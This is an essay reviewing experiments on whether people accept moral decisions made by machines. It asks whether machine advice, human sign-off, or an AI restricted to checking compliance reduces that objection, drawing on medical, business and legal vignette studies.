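# Machine Advice and Human Sign-Off: Do They Answer the Moral Objection to Machine Decisions?

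## The objection to machine moral decisions and how it is measured

Moral aversion to machines is the tendency to judge a moral decision less acceptable because a machine makes it instead of a human. Psychologists have looked for it mainly in medicine, law, war and driving, where a wrong choice can kill someone or keep them in prison. Machines already assist surgeons and advise on criminal sentences, so hospitals and courts that want to use a capable system have to deal with people who would rather it did not make the decisions.

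Two remedies come up repeatedly. In one, the machine advises and a human makes the final decision. The other leaves the decision with the machine but describes it as highly skilled or experienced (expert framing). Lawmakers have tended to favor human involvement. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use, as *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) notes.

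### Rating the decider

Most of the evidence on the objection comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write a short invented case, randomly assign readers to versions that differ in one detail, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups' average answers must come from that detail.

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, ran a series of studies with participants from the United States and Canada, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, some participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and others read that an autonomous computer program would. Everyone then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decider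 to make these decisions, that this decider should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden from making these decisions". The three answers, with the last reverse-scored, give a permissibility rating from 1 to 5. They were consistent enough to treat as one score (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was between .88 and .93 in these studies).

The scale measures readers' views on who may decide, not on whether the choice was good. A reader could think an operation entirely justified and still give the machine that ordered it a 1.

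In the medical case, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation can repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, time is short, and nobody can reach his parents. Half the participants read that Dr. Jones decides to operate, and half that a computer system called HealthComp does. Jason dies. In the military case, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb. Either Colonel Jones or a system named CompNet orders a missile strike, which misses him and kills four children on their way to school. In the legal case, Bigman and Gray asked about parole decisions by a state committee of experts and community representatives or by a supercomputer, without specifying a decision or outcome.

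| Case | Human | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike fails | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike fails, text silent on compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Surgery succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Cohen's d expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual answers; by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large. (The 1.26 for the failed strike is the published figure. The means and standard deviations that the paper prints with it give about 1.17, which changes nothing of substance.)

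The wording of the original surgery and drone texts favored the human. They described the human as having a great capacity for emotional compassion and the machine as "totally lacking" in it. For the fifth row, Bigman and Gray reran the drone case without those phrases, and the gap narrowed only slightly.

The last row matters more. People might rate the machine lower because they expect it to fail, so Bigman and Gray told participants the outcome. When the operation gives Jason back control of his body, the machine still scores 0.72 below the doctor. In a further drone study that varied the outcome, the gap was not reliably different when the strike succeeded than when it failed. Across the rows, the machine that saves the child scores 2.71 and the doctor whose patient dies scores 2.81, but this comparison is loose because the two studies used different participants and the successful version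 also dropped the language about compassion.

Knowing the outcome does not fully remove the suspicion, though. The scale refers to "these decisions", in the plural, so a reader may accept that the machine got this one right but expect it to do badly on the next. That reader is objecting to the machine's likely record, and expert framing might well persuade them.

It is unclear how general the aversion is. Bigman and Gray studied only life-and-death or similarly grave cases, with onlookers as judges, and did not test whether people object as much to machines making decisions of no moral weight. Other measures give mixed results. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 students the trolley dilemma, in which the agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On 100-point scales, the students rated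 the AI's behaviour less moral than a railway worker's (53 against 62) and blamed the AI more (44 against 32), but found the behaviour equally permissible. In a second dilemma, where saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge, ratings of morality, permissibility and wrongness did not detectably differ between a human and an AI. The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an act was permissible, while Bigman and Gray asked whether it was permissible for a certain kind of agent to decide, and the remedies are supposed to address the second question.

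### A missing mind, or nobody to answer

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because machines seem to lack a mind. Researchers who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. After the failed surgery, participants rated Dr. Jones 4.10 out of 5 for agency and 3.96 for experience, and HealthComp 2.31 and 1.12. When Bigman and Gray controlled for these ratings, they could no longer detect the gap in permissibility. The same was true for the failed strike and the successful surgery, but in the parole study part of the gap remained.

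A weakness of this kind of analysis is that both sets of ratings come from the same people at one sitting, so somebody who dislikes the idea of a machine surgeon may rate its mind lower as a result. Bigman and Gray therefore also varied the mind directly, though in a human. A Colonel Jones with high agency scored 3.27 for permissibility, against 2.71 for one with low agency, and experience had a similar effect (3.24 for high, 2.76 for low). If the two effects add, they total roughly one point, which is most of the gap between officer and machine in the failed strike. This is decent support, but it does not show that a machine would gain the same point. When Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp an emotional voice, its permissibility rating hardly changed.

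The other explanation concerns blame. If a doctor's decision kills a child, the doctor can be sued or struck off, but HealthComp cannot be punished in any meaningful way. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. People who think that nobody can hold an AI accountable are less willing to let it decide, according to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Members of the two citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* asked, unprompted, who would be responsible for a wrong automated decision in healthcare, but they did not ask this about recruitment or criminal justice.

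People do blame machines, however, so the phrase "nobody to blame" is inaccurate if taken literally. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews evidence that people get angry at machines and blame them much as they would a person, even though this may be pointless. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each, in which people blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same task. They ascribed more responsibility for the present and the future to the human, which roughly means being in charge of a matter and having to see it through. On this account, a machine decision lacks a person who answers for it.

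When a human makes the final decision, the two explanations of the objection agree about a careful reviewer but differ about a careless one. If people object because the machine has no mind, the objection should shrink to the extent that the human's own thought and feeling go into the choice. A doctor who studies Jason's scans and weighs the machine's advice supplies what the machine lacked, but one who clicks "approve" without looking supplies very little, and people who know that she did so should go on objecting. If people object because there is no one to blame, the click is enough, or nearly enough, because there is now an identifiable, licensed person to hold responsible. Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* suggest that the public does mostly hold physicians responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm.

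A third possibility is that some of the objection remains when the machine only advises. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four preregistered studies, with 2,604 participants in all, on machines that only give moral advice. People preferred human advisors even when the advice was identical, according to Medical Economics. Adding a human mind at the end of the process, or a human to blame, would not completely remove that preference.

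### Where the human can stand

"Keeping a human involved" can mean several arrangements. In order of how much they leave to the machine, and with Jason's surgery as the example, they are:

1. Human alone: Dr. Jones examines the case and decides, without any machine.
2. Human advised by a machine: HealthComp gives a recommendation, and Dr. Jones makes up his own mind with that in hand.
3. Human approving a machine's recommendation: HealthComp picks, and the surgery waits until Dr. Jones signs.
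4. Human able to veto: HealthComp picks, and the surgery goes ahead unless Dr. Jones stops it.
5. Machine alone: HealthComp picks, and nobody stands between its choice and the operating table.

When Dr. Jones is busy elsewhere, the machine's choice takes effect under a veto rule but not under an approval rule, so a veto that nobody ever uses amounts to a machine decision.

Advice and approval are much harder to tell apart. In both, nothing happens without Dr. Jones, and the paperwork may look the same. They differ in review intensity, meaning how much time, information and independent thought he brings to the case before he commits himself. Human sign-off is a person's approval of a machine's recommendation before it takes effect, whether or not that person examined the case. When Dr. Jones is busy, an advisory arrangement can become mere sign-off without anyone changing a rule.

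The usual vocabulary does not separate advice from sign-off. Writers on oversight use "human in the loop" both for a doctor who takes a machine's advice and for one who authorises its decision, and "human on the loop" for a supervisor with a veto. Surveys don't separate them either. Baumann and colleagues offered four levels (human only, human with AI assistance, AI with possible human intervention, AI alone), none of them specific to sign-off. They ran two surveys, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after, each with about 1,500 people and representative of Switzerland. Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, support for leaving decisions to humans only rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Familiarity with AI, at least over those months, did not weaken the objection.

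A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found a milder objection. Average trust was practically the same for human workers (3.41) and for teams of humans and AI (3.43), and lower for AI alone (3.02). The respondents were a few hundred people recruited through an online panel and the researchers' own networks, and the tasks came from everyday life and work, so these figures are weak evidence about attitudes to missile strikes. They do fit the idea that using a machine reduces trust only a little as long as a human stays involved.

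Moving from one arrangement to another can change how acceptable people find a decision and who in effect makes it. Researchers can use vignettes to measure acceptability, but not to find out who in effect decides, because the doctor in a vignette does whatever the text has him do. For that, they need real people to work through cases with a machine that is sometimes wrong, and they need to count how often those people reject its recommendations (the override rate) or drop their own first choice to follow it (the switch rate). The two results can easily differ, since patients might be content with a doctor's signature on choices that the machine in effect made.

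### Side by side, or one at a time

Acceptability also depends on how researchers ask about it. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see only one. People's preferences can reverse from one to the other.

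In one example from Hsee and colleagues, people say what salary they would pay a new programmer. One candidate has written 70 programs in the relevant language and has a grade average of 3.0 on a 5-point scale; the other has written 10 programs and has a 4.9. People who saw both offered the experienced candidate more ($33,200 against $31,200). People who saw only one offered $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Hsee and colleagues explain this with the evaluability hypothesis. Qualities that are hard to judge in isolation weigh more when people can compare candidates. Hardly anyone knows whether 70 programs is a lot until they see the 10, but a 4.9 out of 5 is easy to judge alone.

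Each row in the table of permissibility ratings above is a separate evaluation. The people who gave HealthComp 1.91 did not see Dr. Jones, so the gap is a difference between groups. Bigman and Gray's later test of the advisory role used joint evaluation, in which participants chose among a doctor, a machine and a doctor with a machine's advice. A large majority in such a choice cannot be converted into a rise in a permissibility rating, because the two measure different things. The difference between separate and joint evaluation matters especially for expert framing, since a success rate, like a number of programs, is hard to judge without a comparison. Bigman and Gray found that a machine's better record won people over when it was shown next to the doctor's, but made no detectable difference when people rated a single decider.

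Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either joint or separate evaluation reliably shows people's true view. Both also occur outside the laboratory. A hospital board choosing between a system such as HealthComp and its own surgeons can compare their records, while a parent told that HealthComp has decided to operate has only HealthComp to judge.

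## When the machine advises and a doctor decides

In their seventh study, Bigman and Gray tested the advisory role using the case of Jason, the child who needs a risky operation. They asked 100 people who should decide whether to operate and offered three answers: HealthComp, Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Four people chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice.

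### Three options and a hundred people

Bigman and Gray checked this result with a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if people had no preference. With 100 people and three options, the expected count is 33.3 for each option. For each one, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, then divides by the expected count.

| Who should decide | Actual | Expected | Contribution |
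|---|---|---|---|
| HealthComp | 4 | 33.3 | 25.81 |
| Dr. Jones | 32 | 33.3 | 0.05 |
| Dr. Jones with HealthComp's advice | 64 | 33.3 | 28.21 |

The contributions add up to about 54.1 (54.08 in the paper). If people had no preference, a total above 13.8 would occur less than once in a thousand such studies, and a total of 54 or more about twice in a trillion.

This result is less informative than it looks, because the test rules out only that people choose at random between a surgeon and a computer, which nobody believed. Nearly half of the total comes from the fact that only four people picked HealthComp, which the earlier studies had already made likely. For the advisory role, it is more useful to compare the 64 people who chose the advised doctor with the 32 who wanted no machine. If these 96 people had no preference about the advice, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once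 in a thousand studies. The majority for the advised doctor is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 100 participants, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so support could be anywhere from 55% to 73%, and the share who want no machine could be from 23% to 41%.

Study 7's sample was small by the paper's own standards. For most of the other studies, Bigman and Gray calculated how many people they needed to detect a medium-sized effect and aimed for 120 in each condition. For Study 7, they took the figure of 100 from a different study, which they dropped from the paper during review. They call Study 7 "relatively inconclusive" and say they included it for transparency, to keep it out of the "file drawer" of unpublished results.

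Ninety-six of the 100 people wanted a human to make the final decision, and 68 accepted a machine somewhere in the process. This supports the modest claim that most of them objected to a machine making the decision, but not to a machine being involved.

Some participants may have chosen the advised doctor because he was the middle option, though, between HealthComp alone and Dr. Jones alone. Consumer researchers call this the compromise effect: people tend to pick a middle option because it looks moderate and is easy to justify. Some of the 64 may have chosen on that basis without thinking much about what the advice would add. To test this, one could offer some participants only the doctor with advice and the doctor without it. If about two thirds still chose the doctor with advice, the compromise effect could not be the reason, because he would no longer be the middle option.

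Another of Bigman and Gray's studies partly tests the objection. When people could choose only between Dr. Jones and HealthComp, and the two had equal success rates, 7% chose HealthComp, close to the 4% who chose it from three options. The advised doctor therefore probably drew almost all his support from people who would otherwise have picked the unaided doctor. This could be because people welcome a second opinion or because they avoid extreme options, so the objection stands.

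Participants also did not have to consider that the advice might cost money, take time Jason does not have, or lead a good surgeon to abandon a correct decision. They were not told how Dr. Jones would use the recommendation, so they could imagine him studying it alongside the scans or glancing at it and agreeing. Most presumably imagined the careful version, since the option is framed as his decision. We can't assume they would also approve in a hospital where the doctor has 30 seconds per case.

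Bigman and Gray interpret the choice of the 32 people who preferred the doctor alone as a sign of "tenacious aversion". They may be right, but they don't report asking for reasons. Some of the 32 may have thought that a surgeon doesn't need a computer's opinion, which would show confidence in Dr. Jones rather than dislike of HealthComp.

Bigman and Gray did not collect permissibility ratings in this study, so nobody knows how far advice closes the gap in permissibility between machine and doctor. People might find a decision by an advised doctor as permissible as one by an unaided doctor, or less permissible if they feel that a doctor who consults a computer about a child's life is handing off part of his job. To settle this, a study would need separate groups of readers, each rating one arrangement, and more than one medical case.

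### Patients who would use the machine themselves

Bigman and Gray point out that the people who judged Jason's case had nothing at stake, and wonder whether the aversion would be weaker or stronger in someone whose own child needed the operation. Research on patients as customers comes a little closer to that situation, although most of the medical choices it covers are less dramatic.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge studied these choices in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Patients would pay less for care from an AI than for care from a human, according to the trade publication HealthExec. The researchers attribute the resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will treat people as average cases and miss whatever is unusual about them. In one experiment, the resistance went away when the AI only supported a human provider's decision instead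 of replacing it.

This complaint differs from the ones in the last section. A patient worried about uniqueness neglect may not care whether the machine has feelings or whether anyone can sue it. She wants someone to notice that her case is unusual. A doctor's involvement helps with that only if the doctor looks at her case, so on this explanation, as on the missing-mind account, a signature from someone who hasn't read the file doesn't help her.

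What the human in the experiment does therefore matters, and the published summaries describe it differently. According to NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi teaches, resistance disappeared when the automated provider "offered additional input from a physician". Bonezzi recommended enlisting physicians to "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations. The researchers' article *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that people are comfortable with medical AI if a physician stays in charge of the final decision.

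Giving input, endorsing a recommendation and being in charge of the decision are far apart on the last section's scale of arrangements. If a physician gives input, the AI could still be the provider. Endorsing a recommendation is human sign-off. Dr. Jones is in charge of the decision when HealthComp only advises him. A hospital manager could easily read the advice to "verify and endorse" as permission to add a doctor's signature at the end of an automated process. The finding that patients accept AI when a physician is in charge does not support this practice, because a physician who just endorses may be in charge in name only.

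The word "eliminated" also needs care, because an experiment can fail to detect a gap, or show that any remaining gap is smaller than some amount, but it cannot show that the gap is zero. The gap here was in reluctance to use a medical service. Someone may be willing to have an AI help diagnose a skin complaint and still think that no machine should decide whether a child risks death on the operating table.

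Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on how assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" affects public trust. Laux (2023) reports in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the experiment found people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. He adds that if the human's oversight doesn't work, the trust is misplaced and may harm those people.

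Laux's word "initially" matters because these people have yet to see how the system performs. The assurance itself raised their trust, and an institution can give the same assurance whether its doctor makes up his own mind or approves whatever appears on the screen. The institution faces no penalty in such an experiment if the human turns out to do very little.

Patients may also learn things that a short description leaves out, such as a disagreement between their doctor and the machine. Madanay et al. (2025) studied this in lung cancer screening, where radiologists read low-dose CT scans and an AI may read them differently. Patients' reactions may depend partly on whether the radiologist's recommendation fits their general preference for more or less medical care. A patient who usually wants every available test might therefore find the doctor's final say reassuring only when the doctor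 leans towards caution, and take it badly if the doctor overrules an alarm from the AI. The question didn't come up in Bigman and Gray's three-way choice, which included no disagreement between Dr. Jones and HealthComp.

People seem to view machine advice somewhat less favorably than human advice even before anyone acts on it. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but that the content of the advice often mattered more than its source. This fits what Myers and Everett found about moral advisors, though credibility and preference aren't the same measure. In both studies, the advice goes straight to the reader. When it goes through a doctor instead, the patient may never see it as the machine's advice.

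### What patients want the human for

Ratings and choices don't show what people expect a human to contribute. For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the UK public about medical AI in interviews and long questionnaires in late 2024. They sought varied views, and 17 of the 20 placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. We can't estimate from this sample how common an opinion is in the UK, but we can see people's reasons for holding it.

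As an example, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype triage system for emergency departments that they had helped to build. A patient enters symptoms and medical history on a tablet, connected devices take measurements such as blood pressure and temperature, and DAISY suggests possible conditions, tests and referrals. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects the suggestions. This is roughly the approval arrangement, with some room for the practitioner's own judgement. Eleven of the 20 said they trusted medical AI with reservations or only some of the time, and four didn't trust it.

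One participant thought that a human should always be in the loop in healthcare, for accountability and for an understanding of context. This person held both of the main explanations of the objection, which researchers sometimes set against each other. Another wanted a healthcare professional to review any recommendation before anyone made a decision about the patient. Others would trust the system to decide by itself, at least in some cases. One participant who was worried by unsupervised decisions added that avoiding supervision was the point of having the system.

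Several of the other reasons have little to do with who decides. One participant felt isolated when talking to an AI. Another doubted that a robot would ever understand abuse or tragedy. A third did not want to learn they had cancer from an AI-generated report, and feared the damage of hearing it without human support.

A doctor who signs off DAISY's suggestions in a back office does nothing for these three people, however carefully she reviews each case, but one who sits down with the patient and explains the machine's decision might help them a lot. So a patient can want a human for company and explanation without much minding whether a human or a machine made the decision. The experiments so far can't separate this wish from the wish for a human to decide, because most readers who see "Dr. Jones decides" assume that Dr. Jones will also talk to the family afterwards.

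Some participants saw problems with the human doctor's role. Two said they might find it easier to tell a machine certain things, because a human doctor might judge them. One woman said that doctors sometimes don't take her seriously because of her gender, and thought AI could help correct this, provided it hadn't picked up the same prejudice from its training data. Another participant suspected that people become less thorough when an AI assists them. If so, working with the machine makes human reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes they are there to catch.

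### The machine as the checker

If people don't always trust the human, one could reverse the roles and have a human decide while a machine checks that the decision follows the rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues tested how people react to this in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026). By moral compliance they mean upholding moral rules that others have set, rather than working out what is right. Their cases come from business ethics, so none has a counterpart to Dr. Jones.

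In the first of five experiments, participants read about an athletic shoe company that wanted its sourcing and manufacturing to be ethical. Either a self-learning AI called Evalu8 or one of the company's executives had to check this across its sites. The AI and the executive did the same work and had completed the same ethics training, and the text mentioned that being lax could be profitable. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy the shoes. The second experiment used milk and T-shirts instead, and the third used a bank. In the fourth, which was again about shoes, some participants were told that the checker had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

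| Case | AI checks | Human checks | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| Shoes again, nothing known about the checker | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| Shoes again, checker with a bad record | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

All scores are on seven-point scales, and different people read the AI and human versions. The machine comes out ahead in every row, mostly by a small margin. (In the last two rows the differences aren't quite reliable taken one at a time, though they are when Nyilasy and colleagues analyse the whole experiment together.)

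The bank result is the most relevant to the moral objection. The other rows measure only whether people would buy the product, and someone may buy shoes from a company whose methods they dislike. The bank score also includes questions about how appropriate the checker's role was, which Nyilasy and colleagues adapted from Bigman and Gray. The machine still led when they analysed those questions separately, so the usual gap between human and machine was reversed on something close to a permissibility rating. In the milk and T-shirt versions, the company halted operations whenever the checker flagged a decision, which amounts to giving the machine a veto over humans.

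Nyilasy and colleagues think that people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of ulterior motives. In the bank experiment, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives as weaker (3.02 on a seven-point scale, against 4.36 for the human), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage. As with the mind ratings in the last section, though, the same people gave both answers at one sitting.

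They designed the fourth experiment to get around that weakness. If suspicion explains the AI's lead, the lead should vanish once people have equally good reason to suspect both checkers. It barely changed, from 0.32 without the bad record to 0.30 with it. But participants still suspected the human with a bad record more than the AI with one (5.34 against 4.84). Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a deep-seated belief that people cheat out of self-interest. That is plausible, but the unequal suspicion means the experiment failed to provide the test they wanted.

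The human also did badly in these cases for a simpler reason. He was a company executive, and in most versions the participants knew that the firm paid its executives according to profit. Few people would choose him to police the company's labour practices. An outside inspector with no stake in the result would have done better against Evalu8, and Dr. Jones, who as far as anyone knows gains nothing by operating on Jason, would do better still.

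The last experiment directly compared moral compliance with moral decision-making. Nyilasy and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their plan in advance, and it had 302 participants in the United States. They all read about a clothing company that could raise its profits by tolerating questionable suppliers. One group read that the company had already signed up to outside rules on the treatment of workers and needed someone to apply them consistently. The other read that it had no such rules yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then moved a slider to show whether a human called Everett (0) or the AI Evalu8 (100) would lead to more ethical outcomes in the role.

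The average was 46.89 when the AI applied the rules and 34.47 when it defined them, a fairly small but reliable difference (d = 0.34). Both averages are on the human's side of the midpoint, 50. The first, from a group of 153 people, is only about one standard error below 50, so it is consistent with no overall preference. The second is more than five standard errors below, a clear preference for Everett. Limiting the AI to applying the rules therefore removed most of its disadvantage but did not give it an advantage.

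The average answer in the rule-applying group was near the middle, but opinions were strongly divided. The standard deviation was 38 points. It would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the slider, so many participants must have answered towards one end or the other. About as many were convinced that the machine should do this job as that it shouldn't.

Oddly, the AI led in four experiments but only drew level in the fifth. One likely reason is that participants in the earlier experiments saw a single checker, while those in the fifth compared Evalu8 with Everett. Another is that Everett was no longer described as an executive. Nyilasy and colleagues dropped the word to make sure it wasn't driving the earlier results, and it may well have been. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

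Participants' reasons differed in the expected direction. Among those who judged the rule-applying role, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who judged the rule-defining role. Among those who judged the rule-defining role, 52% said that moral matters need a human because they involve emotion, subjectivity or complexity, compared with 33% of those who judged the rule-applying role.

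In Jason's hospital, an equivalent would be HealthComp checking whether Dr. Jones had tried to reach the parents and had recorded the risks. People would probably object to that less than to HealthComp choosing the operation. But no rule fixes whether a 5% chance of killing a child is worth taking to spare him paralysis, and participants didn't want to leave that choice to the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that applying rules may involve some discretion when they are ambiguous or conflict. They add that an AI that starts to reinterpret the rules it polices is moving towards moral decision-making, and that people who notice this may change their minds about it.

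## How much human review the public asks for in legal decisions

Participants in the medical studies were not told how long Dr. Jones would spend on HealthComp's recommendation. Legal scholars have begun to specify the amount of human review. They describe a court or public office that uses an algorithm, state how closely an official looks at the cases, and ask people how fair the procedure is. This is procedural fairness, which concerns how an authority reaches its decision, not who gains from it. The fairness gap is the difference in rated fairness between the same decision made by a human and by a machine.

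*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people saw human judges as fairer than machine judges in vignettes about a consumer refund, a bail decision and a prison sentence. People also expected a human judge to be more accurate and more thorough, and the paper attributes the fairness gap more to these beliefs than to doubts about whether the parties could have their say or whether the judge understood them. This suggests that if people prefer a human judge because they expect her to go through the case properly, a judge who glances at an algorithm's recommendation and signs it would restore very little of the perceived fairness.

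### Four ways to order a police search

For *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three decisions in random order. In one, the police consider searching everybody in a small area of a city for weapons. In another, a school admissions board accepts or rejects an applicant according to her chance of graduating. In the third, an immigration authority assigns a refugee to a place where she is likely to find work.

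All three decisions followed the same procedure for any one participant, and four groups read about four different procedures. In the police case they ran as follows:

- Human alone: a senior officer analyses past assaults in depth, estimates the risk in each area, and decides whether to order searches.
- High involvement: an algorithm does the same analysis and presents its estimate to the officer. The decision "will never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the officer always makes an in-depth analysis too.
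- Low involvement: the algorithm presents its estimate, and the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The officer makes an analysis only in some cases.
- Machine alone: the algorithm orders the searches or doesn't, and the officer cannot override it.

High involvement is a clear case of the advisory role. Low involvement is mostly human sign-off, with an occasional full review. Participants read in both cases that the officer had discretion, so any automatic agreement came from the officer's habit, not a rule.

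They then rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Case | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admission | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Across the three cases, participants rated the human 0.25 points fairer than the machine. Low human involvement closed 0.20 points of that gap, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach could not detect a difference between low involvement and the human working alone. High involvement was rated fairer than every other procedure, including the human alone. Going from low to high involvement added 0.36 points, more than the whole gap between human and machine. These participants did respond to the intensity of review, but they needed little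 of it to rate the procedure about as fair as one without a machine.

All of these differences are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 when calculating what their study could detect. With that figure, the fairness gap is a Cohen's d of about 0.16, compared with 1.61 in Bigman and Gray's parole case. The two studies used different questions, and a person can think a procedure is fair enough while still believing that a machine shouldn't make the decision. The wording may also have weakened the contrast. Even in the machine-alone version, a police officer collects the information, and participants were asked about the procedure by which "the police" come to their decision, so some of them probably rated the police.

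In school admissions, people cared whether an official mostly followed the algorithm, but the overall averages hide this because results differed between cases. Low involvement in admissions scored 0.29 below the human board, a reliable difference, and recovered only about a third of the fairness gap. In refugee placement, low involvement and the human decision-maker scored nearly the same. In policing, low involvement scored 0.23 above the human officer, though that difference could easily be chance.

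The police case is odd because a human officer scored no better than a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that participants had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. *Artificial fairness?*, a 2021 paper on police decisions, also reports no overall difference in how fair people rated officers' decisions made with and without an algorithm. If people don't trust the officer much, replacing him with a machine should change their ratings little. It is more surprising that the officer and machine together scored half a point higher than either did alone.

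### Why a second analysis helps

Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. High involvement was rated highest at 5.2, followed by low involvement at 5.01, the human alone at 4.90 and the machine alone at 4.83. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach estimated how much of each procedure's effect on fairness these expectations explained. Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of the advantage of high involvement over the human alone, which makes sense, since two analyses of the same file should catch more than a single analysis. It did not explain the machine's disadvantage, because people thought the machine less fair than the official even though they expected it to be about as accurate.

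This fits poorly with Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's explanation, which gives beliefs about accuracy a large role. The cases and measures differ, and both analyses rely, like Bigman and Gray's mind ratings, on answers given at one sitting. Still, it is some evidence that people object to machine decisions even when they think the machine is good at the job. At equal expected accuracy, participants also rated low involvement slightly less fair than the human alone, although the evidence for this difference is marginal (p = .067).

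Two further questions asked how much participants would want the procedure used if they were personally concerned, and how much they would want it used for the general public. The answers did not seem to differ. This bears on Bigman and Gray's worry that their participants had nothing at stake, but briefly imagining oneself as a refugee is very different from being one. Each participant knew only one of the four procedures, so these are separate evaluations, and no one had to choose between procedures or weigh high human involvement against its drawbacks.

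Under high involvement, the official does everything he would have done without the algorithm and also reads its estimate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that this gives up the efficiency that makes algorithms attractive to governments. A department that buys an algorithm to save time will be tempted to move from high to low involvement. Judging by the overall ratings, the public would then view its officials much as it did before they had the algorithm, though they would have less work to do.

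### A brief look by a judge

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final authority. The researchers call the last of these the hybrid procedure.

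According to the University of Hong Kong's 2026 notice of a talk on the study, the experiment also varied whether the judge made a "thorough" or a "brief" review, in both the purely human court and the hybrid one. Including a hurried judge without an algorithm helps to separate the effect of the hurry from the effect of the algorithm.

As in earlier studies, the algorithm alone scored lower on fairness than the human. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal, and Chen and colleagues describe the ratings as insensitive to review intensity. If the participants were spread evenly over the five arrangements, there were about 1,500 in each, so a remaining gap of any practical importance would probably have shown up.

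This result goes against the prediction that people want thoroughness from a judge. Perhaps participants assumed that a judge's brief review is still competent, as they might with an experienced doctor who reads an X-ray in seconds. Or perhaps they wanted a person who answers for the decision and can be appealed to, which a brief review provides as well as a long one. Accountability explains the result more easily than the machine's lack of a mind does. But the experiment doesn't separate accountability from the assumption of competence. A further study could test this by telling some participants that the brief review misses things.

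The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The findings on race looked somewhat different earlier in the study. In September 2025, when the study had just over 4,800 observations, a Tinbergen Institute abstract reported a smaller gap between human and robot courts among Black participants than among White ones. The Hong Kong notice of March 2026, after a second experiment, reported that Black participants rated the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did.

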